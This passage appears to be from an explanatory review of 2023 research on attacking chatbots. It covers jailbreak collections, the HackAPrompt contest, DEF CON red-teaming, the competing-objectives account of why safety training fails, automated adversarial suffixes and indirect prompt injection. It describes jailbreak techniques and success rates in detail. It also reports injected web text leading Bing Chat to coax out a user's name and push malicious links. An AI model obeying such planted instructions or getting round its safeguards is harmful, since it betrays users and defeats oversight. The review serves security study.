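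Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days. From September 2023, about three-quarters of the new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts, where a beginner could copy one. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The collection probably misses many prompts that their writers kept private.

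To test how well the prompts worked, the team took five from each of the eleven large clusters. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as fraud, malware and political lobbying. The team tried each question five times with each of the 55 jailbreaks, a total of 107,250 attempts per model, on six models including GPT-3.5 (the model behind the free ChatGPT), GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question, and it was right on about 90% of the 400 replies that the researchers had also labelled by hand.

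On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks worked in 68.5% of attempts on average, and the best one worked in 99.8%. The average is hard to interpret because the model answered 41% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all. Jailbreaks raised the answer rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity. They lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying, because some of the characters they set up refused tasks that ChatGPT would have done if asked directly. The illegal activity figure is much better evidence than the overall average that jailbreaks defeated the model's safety training.

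Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it answered the question, for example by giving specific steps, but did not test whether the steps would work. Anthropic's red-teaming study had a similar weakness.

The team repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, with the same prompts.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Forbidden questions answered without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success of the best jailbreak |
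|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Publicly shared jailbreaks worked nearly as well on the June version as on the March one, but most failed on the November version. All three versions answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak at nearly the same rate. When the researchers pasted in one of the failed jailbreaks and then asked for the sum of one and one, the November version refused to answer. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself.

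OpenAI's measure had made copying old prompts much less useful, but an attacker could still get through by editing one. Misspelling 10% of the words in the jailbreaks raised the success rate of the best one from 47.7% to 85.7%, and it usually took fewer than ten variations to exceed a prompt's original rate. Three jailbreaks from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time with no changes. Three separate filters that the team placed around the March version of GPT-3.5, including OpenAI's own moderation tool, lowered the average success rate by at most 9.1 percentage points.

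The paper also reports that five jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of them had "persisted online for over 240 days". The 240 days is how long the prompt had circulated. It doesn't show that the prompt worked on OpenAI's current model throughout that time, because the 95% figure comes from versions frozen in March 2023. Tests on the three versions show only that effectiveness fell sometime between June and November.

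Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, to the makers of three other models, and to the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report.

### HackAPrompt

A contest can record the attempts that people don't think worth sharing, which collections of shared prompts leave out. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. The organisers came mainly from the University of Maryland, the Canadian research institute Mila and the education company Towards AI. Thirteen sponsors provided funding, credits and books. They included OpenAI and Preamble, the company that had reported prompt injection to OpenAI in 2022. The prizes totalled $37,500.

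The contest had ten tasks, each much like Goodside's translation example. For each task, the organisers wrote a developer's prompt, modelled on real applications, with a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed phrase boasting of having been hacked or, in some tasks, reveal a hidden key. Harder tasks blocked certain words or broke up the contestant's text with extra characters, and the last one accepted only emojis. Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google. The organisers chose a fixed, harmless phrase so that a computer could check success and nobody would have to generate dangerous material to win.

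The contest's organisers had written the prompts using the best practice of the time and believed they were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten tasks within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, the emoji task, which may have no solution. In one task, several teams got the model to reveal its hidden key with an input only two tokens long. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defences written into the prompt "*do not* work". The contest is strong evidence for this because thousands of people had looked for an input that would get past the defences.

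The contest is much weaker evidence on how often an attack succeeds, because it produced two very different rates.

| Where contestants entered the prompt | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice area | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Official submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

Contestants used the practice area to try out ideas, so its success rate includes early drafts and many attempts at the hardest tasks. The official submissions were mostly prompts that had already worked in the practice area. Neither rate measures how likely a stranger's first attempt would be to succeed against a working product. The practice rate, about one success in thirteen tries, does give a rough sense of the effort involved. That effort would discourage few attackers, because each try takes only a little typing.

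The scoring also shaped what people wrote. A successful prompt's score was its task's difficulty, rated from 1 to 10, times the difference between a fixed number and the prompt's length in tokens, so shorter prompts scored higher. Real jailbreaks had no such incentive to be short, and those in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens. The organisers also doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT, which had been the hardest target in early tests. ChatGPT received about five times as many practice prompts as GPT-3, which the organisers had expected to be the most popular target.

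In the contest, ChatGPT often printed the winning phrase and then kept talking, which did not count as a success. One team found that it could fill the prompt with thousands of extra tokens, so that the model had room for only a very short reply. Scores on ChatGPT rose sharply once this technique spread. The organisers argue that exact output also matters outside the contest, since an attacker who wants a model to issue a command to other software must get the command exactly right. This is a fair defence of the rule for such applications, but the technique would be useless to someone who wants instructions for a crime, because that requires a long answer.

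Inie and colleagues also suggested that a fixed phrase may have influenced the strategies people chose. The phrase broke no safety rule, so HackAPrompt tested direct prompt injection, and its results provide little evidence of how often jailbreaks work.

Schulhoff and colleagues published the paper as a preprint in November 2023 and released the prompts. They had told the sponsors about the release beforehand but did not give companies an early look at the prompts. They argued that working jailbreaks were already easy to find online and that the data would help defenders more than attackers. They also warned that at least 6,000 of the prompts worked only some of the time, and that others might stop working as companies updated their models.

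### The DEF CON event

The best-known test of 2023 took place over two and a half days in August at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs the convention's AI section, organised it with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform built by Scale AI. The organisers called it the largest public red-teaming event ever, although HackAPrompt had attracted more people online.

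The White House supported the event. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post of 29 August, described it as the first public assessment of its kind, with models supplied by the leading companies. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, attended. Companies had reasons to keep such findings private, so getting eight of them to accept public testing was an achievement whatever the results.

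The organisers also wanted a wider range of testers than companies usually hire. According to their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, told KQED that people from different backgrounds speak and reason differently, so they would find different faults.

Participants chose tasks from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. Getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50. Another task was to make a model claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's license. One participant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023).

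Only some of these tasks tested security. Bowman's success was a privacy failure under attack, similar to what happened to Bing Chat, but a chatbot can make a false claim about history with no attacker present. The mixture was reasonable for an event meant to show the public many kinds of fault, though a total of successful attempts would combine quite different ones. The points also gave people a reason to prefer some tasks over others, as the scores in HackAPrompt had.

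The trade publication CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models on the market. Detailed results took longer to appear. The Irish Times' *When hackers descended to test AI* (2023) reported on 31 August that Avijit Ghosh, a lecturer in AI ethics, would help write an analysis in the coming months, and that the organisers planned to present results to the United Nations in September. A public report followed in 2024, and *Foreign Policy*'s *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered it on 3 April, nearly eight months after the event.

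Eight months passed before the public could read the DEF CON report, which was a long time for this kind of evidence. Microsoft had blocked Liu's wording within days, and most of the jailbreaks that worked on GPT-3.5 in June 2023 failed on the November version. The companies had therefore had ample time to change or replace the models the report described. Its findings on the kinds of fault that ordinary people could uncover would stay relevant longer than any particular attack would keep working. Humane Intelligence's researchers said that public red teaming was no substitute for other measures. The event had also covered only text, at a time when companies were adding images, audio and video.

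The organisers changed the format for a later contest at DEF CON. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, explains that AI Village wanted to get beyond one-off jailbreaks. AI Village asked entrants to find major flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer sets out what a model is supposed to do.

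## What did the academic papers of 2023 add about jailbreaks?

The people who shared jailbreaks online in early 2023 showed that users could make chatbots break their rules, but few of them recorded how often a prompt worked or could explain why. Between April and July, university researchers sorted public jailbreaks, measured how often they succeeded, proposed causes, and tried to prove that safety training would always leave some weakness. At the end of July, a team centred on Carnegie Mellon University published software that found jailbreaks automatically. Some of these worked on commercial chatbots, even though the software had no access to their inner workings.

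### Sorting the public jailbreaks

In May, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts that users had posted on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing them. Three of the researchers classified the prompts separately, compared their results and revised the categories until they agreed. They ended up with ten patterns, which they grouped into three types:

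- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, as role-play does, while the user still asks the forbidden question.
- Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as continuing a story or translating a passage, and the finished work contains the answer.
- Privilege escalation tells the model that it has entered a special mode without restrictions.

Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five. Some prompts used more than one type. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending was popular because it takes no special knowledge, whereas a translation trick requires knowing two languages.

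These categories mostly describe how a user writes a jailbreak and reveal little about the weakness it exploits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, matches the ten patterns to its own finer classification, where those under attention shifting fall into several unrelated categories.

To test the prompts, the team wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five times with each jailbreak, which made 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand. The jailbreaks worked in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives GPT-4 the higher figure by mistake, but its tables have the right ones.)

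Both averages are too high because they include political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, two of the eight uses tested. OpenAI's policy prohibited both, but GPT-4 answered every question about them even without a jailbreak. For the other six uses, the success rate is 82.9% on GPT-3.5 and 66.1% on GPT-4. GPT-4 answered only 5.3% of those questions when asked directly, so the jailbreaks still made a large difference. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with political lobbying in their larger collection.

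Liu and colleagues also ranked the patterns, but with much less evidence. Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken had the highest success rate, at 93.5%, and disguising the question as a computer program had the lowest, at 69.0%, but only two prompts used each of these patterns. Disguising the question often failed because ChatGPT explained the program without answering the question. A jailbreak can therefore fail because the model misunderstands the prompt, as well as because of its safety training.

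The paper also followed the DAN role-play as users revised it. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and DAN 9.0, which appeared about a week later, succeeded in all 200. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to OpenAI learning to block the older wording. That is plausible, but the newer prompts may have been better written, and the test could not separate the two explanations.

### Why safety training fails

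Counting jailbreaks could not explain why a chatbot would refuse a plain question but answer it when it was framed as a story about a villain. In July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. The three Berkeley researchers had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so they reasoned from what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about training.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributed some jailbreaks to "competing objectives". A company trains a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these aims against one another. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement and then ask for something forbidden. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, so the model follows it, as it was trained to. Once the reply has begun with agreement, a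 refusal would be a very unlikely continuation in ordinary text, so the model tends to go on and answer. On this account, DAN worked because it combined a dense set of instructions with a fixed way of starting each reply.

The other cause was "mismatched generalization". A model learns to predict text from a huge, varied collection, but its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. It may therefore understand kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard code for turning data into letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in this code and often answered them.

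The team built new jailbreaks from these two ideas. They tested 30 methods, including controls and four popular role-plays from Jailbreak Chat, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test set had only 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from the red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues had released. The set was demanding because the companies had used requests like these when they trained their models.

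A second set contained 317 requests written by GPT-4, none of which GPT-4 or Claude would answer directly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not adjust their methods to suit it. They tried only their three best methods on it. In both tests they read the replies themselves and counted a jailbreak as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer.

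| Method | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% | 0%, by selection | 0%, by selection |
| AIM, a popular role-play | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The last row is for an attacker who keeps trying different methods, 28 for the small set and three for the large one. Most single techniques did much worse. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer by agreeing worked on 22% of the 32 requests, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 34%.

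Anthropic seems to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the AIM role-play prompt never worked on it. Claude even refused a harmless request that the researchers put inside such a role-play. But combinations of other techniques still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so defending against a known attack didn't protect Claude from these.

Wei and colleagues also made small changes to their jailbreaks to test the proposed causes. When they replaced the agreeable opening in one jailbreak with "Hello!", its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another jailbreak set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and when the team reversed those rules, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, as the theory of competing objectives predicts. But the test used 32 requests, so these drops amount to about five and eight answers.

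Base64 requests also exposed a weakness in GPT-4 that the less capable GPT-3.5 lacked. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the coded requests, and the researchers labelled 91% of its replies unclear, but GPT-4 could read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale would not fix jailbreaks, because every new skill gives attackers another way to phrase a request. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't catch a request in a code it can't read.

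The experiments support the two causes but do not prove them. A jailbreak inspired by a theory may work for some other reason, and the strongest ones combined techniques based on both causes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was only indirect, since they could not examine the models' training or internals. They also did not score the accuracy of the answers, though they said that many looked informative.

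Later researchers have treated the account with similar caution. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents its experiments with combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalization, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. Work by Ye and colleagues in 2026 suggests a further cause, that models confuse the user's text with their own reasoning. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they could measure this cause inside an open model.

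### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, first published in April 2023) used a mathematical argument to show why training a model until a bad behaviour is extremely rare might not solve the problem.

They treat a language model as a blend of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

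$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is the badly behaved part, $P_+$ is the well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the bad part's share before anyone has typed anything. Good safety training makes $\alpha$ tiny. A prompt $s$ then changes the balance, because the model adapts to the text in front of it. The new odds of the bad part against the good part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

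The second fraction measures how much more likely the bad part is than the good part to produce the prompt. If the odds start at a million to one against the bad part, and it is ten times as likely as the good part to produce each sentence of the prompt, the odds are about even after six sentences and a thousand to one in favour of the bad part after nine. The model then behaves almost exactly as the bad part would.

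The main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. They assume that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative level after any prompt. They then prove that some prompt will push the whole model's average score below that level plus a small margin $\epsilon$, and that this prompt's length in sentences need be no more than

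$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

The quantity $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average difference between the two parts in each sentence. Wolf and colleagues estimate that it lies between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. If the bad part starts with a share of one in a hundred million and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between about one and four and a half sentences. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by less than a sentence and a half.

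Other common defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without ruling it out. A protective system prompt adds length in proportion to its own. Generating several replies and choosing the best adds length only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of replies, which for sixteen replies is about half a sentence at most. In Anthropic's red-teaming study, the models that chose among sixteen replies were the hardest to attack. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that a suitable prompt exists, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had to find one.

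The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The bad part has some share of the model, however small. The theorem does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed altogether.
- The bad part stays bad on average after every possible prompt.
- The two parts remain different by at least $\beta$ per sentence, however long the text becomes.
- The model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and one sentence is enough to judge its behaviour.

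The requirement that the model be a blend is the easiest to meet, because anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts on paper. It is much harder to establish whether a real model contains a part that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinct at every length.

The proof also builds its prompt by drawing sentences from the bad part, which nobody can extract from a real model. After Meta released Llama 2 in July, Wolf and colleagues added tests that used a substitute. They trained a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model to express disagreeable views and fed sentences from this copy to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to write much as the copy did, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A second test, with statements against immigration, gave similar results.

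So the mechanism can operate in at least one real model, but the evidence doesn't go much further. Companies train their models much more directly to refuse instructions for a weapon than to avoid disagreeable opinions. The theorem also doesn't cover filters or limits on prompt length, which a commercial chatbot may have. Wolf and colleagues accept that a length limit could help in theory. Their claim that any realistic safety training "can be reversed" by a prompt therefore goes beyond what they proved about real products. But the theorem does give a good reason not to assume that a chatbot that rarely gives bad answers in ordinary use can't be prompted to give them.

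### From weak automated attacks to strong ones

An attacker who knows that a bad prompt exists still has to find it, and people had been searching by hand. Automated searches had long worked better on images than on text. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues) tested whether existing automated methods could break chatbots with safety training.

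The tests covered three open models, which anyone could download and examine. GPT-2 was neither a chatbot nor safety-trained, a version of Meta's LLaMA could chat but had no explicit safety training, and Vicuna was a chatbot built on LLaMA and trained against harmful replies. The software could change up to 30 tokens to try to make each model produce a particular piece of toxic text. In the setting that favoured the attacker, the better of two methods succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna.

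Carlini and colleagues warned against taking this as proof that safety training worked. Their methods had also failed on test cases where they knew a successful input existed and a brute-force search could find it, so the failure on Vicuna showed mainly that the methods were weak. The team easily made open models that accept pictures, where software can adjust each pixel gradually, produce harmful text. They predicted that better text attacks might do the same to models that accept only text.

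The better attack came within weeks, on 27 July, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a way to find jailbreaks automatically. The version now online lists six authors, including Carlini and Milad Nasr, who also co-wrote the June study, although the university's announcement named only four researchers.

The attack leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens, a suffix, after it. The software looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Mathematically, it tries to minimise

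$$-\log P(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request and suffix})$$

which becomes smaller as the opening becomes more probable. Wei and colleagues had used the same weakness by asking for an agreeable opening in plain words. Zou and colleagues had software make many small changes to the suffix, guided by the open model's internal calculations, and keep the changes that helped most. They also searched for one suffix that would work on many requests and several models at once, since an attacker could reuse it as Wallace and colleagues had reused their universal triggers in 2019.

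"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" introduced AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful pieces of text and 500 harmful instructions, to measure its attack. In a test on 100 of the pieces of text, the attack made Vicuna print the exact words for 88 and the smallest chat version of Llama 2 for 57. AutoPrompt, the best earlier method tested, succeeded on 25 with Vicuna and three with Llama 2.

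The harmful instructions were closer to what a jailbreaker wants, and a reply counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The team used 25 instructions to find a single suffix, then tried it on 100 new instructions. It worked for 98% of them on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an older search method, also reached 98% on Vicuna when it searched for an agreeable opening to the reply, but only 35% on Llama 2. The new search method therefore made the difference on Llama 2, while the choice of goal probably mattered more on Vicuna. The change of goal may explain part of the gap from the June study, which had demanded specific toxic words.

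Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had attacked chatbots this way before, since their method made only small improvements to older ones. They suggested that earlier researchers had mostly attacked classifiers, which sort text into categories. An attack on a classifier is interesting only if the altered text keeps its meaning for a human reader, so adding nonsense proves little. But a chatbot should refuse a harmful request even when nonsense follows it.

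### How well the attack transferred

The team had not intended to attack commercial products, whose makers don't let outsiders run the calculations that the search needs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the researchers had already jailbroken Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

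An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to make it. To measure transfer, Zou and colleagues found suffixes using versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models, using 388 harmful instructions that were not part of the search.

| Model | No attack | One suffix, found on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
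|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts an instruction as a success if any of the four suffixes works, so it overstates the chance of success on a single try. It does reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve, since someone who wants one harmful answer would try all four. The paper also reports some of the rates inconsistently, giving 46.9% for GPT-4 in one place and 53.6% in another.

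The figure for Google's PaLM 2 isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers ran the model with its usual randomness, checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. For Bard, Google's public chatbot, they show an example of harmful output but no success rate.

The suffixes rarely transferred to Claude 2, working on only about eight of the 388 instructions. The paper's example of Claude 2's output also required an extra manual step before the harmful request. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, which could mean that newer models were becoming safer.

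They also suggested that the suffixes may have worked less well on Claude 2 because Vicuna, the model used to find them, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. In research on images, attacks transfer much better between two models when one has learned from the other's output. If the same is true here, it would explain why suffixes found on Vicuna worked best on GPT-3.5, and their low success rate on Claude 2 would be weak evidence that Claude 2 was robust. In one comparison, suffixes found on models trained with Claude's answers transferred better, on average, to a group of closed models. This fits the explanation but does not test it directly on Claude 2. Claude's public website also seemed to block some requests before they reached the model, which could have lowered the success rate further.

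Other results showed that suffixes did not transfer reliably between models. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which often asked what the user meant. A longer search could also make a suffix less effective on other models, because the suffix became too closely fitted to the ones used in the search. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

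As in earlier studies, nobody checked whether the harmful answers would have been useful to a criminal, and later researchers re-examined both the transfer rates and the scoring. Even the lower rates were important, because keeping a model private had previously seemed to protect it against attacks that depend on its internal calculations. Matt Fredrikson, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, pointed out that attackers could now study small, free models and use what they learned on a much larger private one.

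### How companies and the press responded

The paper, which was later widely cited, made the news the day it appeared. In *The New York Times*, Metz (2023) reported that anyone could use the method to get "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information" from any of the leading chatbots. This was an exaggeration, given the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2. Metz also connected the paper to a debate about open models. Meta had recently released its technology for anyone to use, and critics said this could spread powerful AI with few controls. Meta and others replied that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks.

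The researchers had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta before publication, though according to the *Times*, the first three learned of the methods only earlier that week. That left those companies time for little more than blocking particular suffixes. The team published some suffixes and withheld others. They justified publication by arguing that handwritten jailbreaks were already easy to find and that any determined group could have discovered the method.

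None of the three companies that replied to the *Times* claimed to have a complete fix. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for their disclosure and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important safeguards into Bard, "like the ones posited by this research", and would keep improving them.

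Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its safeguards. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had helped test the model behind ChatGPT before its release, said it showed how brittle existing defences were.

The researchers expected companies to block the examples in the paper but doubted that anyone could fix the underlying problem. A company can block a known suffix, but the software can quickly find new ones. A detector for strange text might help, but similar detectors for images had failed repeatedly because attackers learned to fool the detector and the model together. A company could also use adversarial training, which means training its model on many examples of the attack. This is the most effective defence researchers have found for image classifiers,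 but it tends to make them less accurate at their ordinary work and usually protects against only a narrow range of attacks.

Zou and colleagues left open whether adversarial training would work better for chatbots. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could adequately address the problem, "if at all", and whether it should limit where people use language models. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from a chatbot's offensive or dangerous text might not yet be especially severe. He was more concerned that attackers might use similar means to hijack systems that would act without human supervision. For the moment, he said, "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening".

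## Were the flaws limited to what a user could make a chatbot say?

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and receives the forbidden answer. During 2023, companies let chatbots read web pages, use plugins (add-ons that connect a chatbot to other services) and open their users' email and files. A stranger could then attack a user without using the chatbot themselves, by planting text where it would read it. Researchers also found weaknesses that existed before any conversation began. ChatGPT had memorised some of its training text, outsiders could alter the data that models learn from, and a customer could undo a model's safety training for less than 20 cents.

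### Instructions planted in a web page

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Unlike the prompt injections that Goodside and others had made public in 2022, this kind did not require the attacker to type directly into the system.

An attack only requires the user to ask an innocent question that leads the chatbot to a page containing planted text. That text can then make the model manipulate the user through the conversation or use any tools the application gives it. Greshake and colleagues compared having a model read such text to running a stranger's program.

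To get the text to the model, an attacker can put it on a website and push the site up the search results, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, leave it in a comment in shared code, or trick people into pasting it themselves. Text on a web page can be invisible to a human reader and still reach the model.

Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look in an address book and keep notes, but all the content was prepared in advance, so it never reached a real site or person. They also attacked two real products, Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, so the team put its instructions in a page stored on its own computer, where the public could not come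 across them.

| What the planted text got the system to do | Where the team showed it |
|---|---|
| Coax out the user's name and put it in a link for the attacker | Bing Chat, mock assistant |
| Announce a fake prize and ask the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Pass off a malicious link as an urgent browser update | Bing Chat |
| Summarise sources wrongly, or deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
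| Stall, or run useless searches | Bing Chat |
| Email the planted text to the user's contacts | Mock assistant |
| Fetch new orders from the attacker's server | Mock assistant |
| Save the planted text in its notes and obey it again in a later session | Mock assistant |
| Suggest the attacker's code to a programmer | GitHub Copilot, much less reliably in larger projects |

In one test of Bing Chat, planted text told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not suggest a method. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather, and the chatbot asked about the journalist's plans, work and pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, and the link contained the name spelled backwards.

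In another test, the planted text told Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times*. The chatbot went further and searched for evidence against the newspaper, then cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge as proof that the paper had lost credibility.

At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak. The same sort of text got through when it came from a web page, so Microsoft seems to have been filtering users' messages but not web pages.

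None of these tests produced a success rate. Greshake and colleagues wrote that measuring one properly would require testing many user questions, several versions of each attack and whole conversations, and they left this for later work. They reported that their attacks often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, and that an instruction to stop Bing Chat from searching worked often but not every time. They ran the mock assistant on a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies. This makes a result easy to repeat, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work if the user worded the question differently.

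A single successful attack is strong evidence of a security flaw. It proves that text from a web page can take control of the chatbot, and an attacker who plants text on a busy page can still find victims even if the attack fails with most visitors. But one success doesn't show whether the attack would work on one visitor in two or one in a thousand, whether a rival product is any safer, or whether a fix has helped. The researchers also played the victims themselves, so their tests show that Bing Chat would ask for a name or recommend a bad link, but not how many people would have given their name or followed the link.

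### Plugins and private data

Greshake and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's plugins and could not test them, but others soon tested them. Willison kept a dated record of their findings in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

On 14 April he described an attack by Roman Samoilenko that worked on ChatGPT's website without any plugin. A hostile website could add instructions to any text that a visitor copied and pasted into ChatGPT. Those instructions could lead the model to display an image from another site and write part of the conversation into the image's address, which the browser would send to the server that held the image.

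A month later Willison noted the first injection against a plugin that he had seen in the wild. Someone had added instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript, and a plugin that summarised videos passed them to ChatGPT. On 19 May, he reported that Johann Rehberger had used a web page to steal email. When one plugin opened the page, instructions on the page led ChatGPT to fetch a recent message from a Gmail account through a second plugin, then send a summary of it to another web address through the first.

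The email attack was weaker evidence than Goodside's 2022 examples, because Rehberger published a screenshot but withheld the attack text, so readers could not try it themselves. Each of these cases is also a single success by someone who chose the target and the moment. Still, Samoilenko and Rehberger reached the same result by different routes, on products the public was using.

In the autumn, Google gave its chatbot Bard access to users' personal documents. By 4 November, Willison was reporting the first injection attack on that feature. The attack arrived in a shared document and sent out earlier parts of the conversation. Willison called such attacks "inevitable any time you combine access to private data with exposure to untrusted inputs".

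### Training text recovered from ChatGPT

Private data can also come out of the model itself. In November 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and five universities showed this for ChatGPT. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, began by separating two kinds of memorisation. Write $\mathrm{Gen}(p)$ for the text a model produces from a prompt $p$, and let $x$ be a passage from its training data. In both kinds

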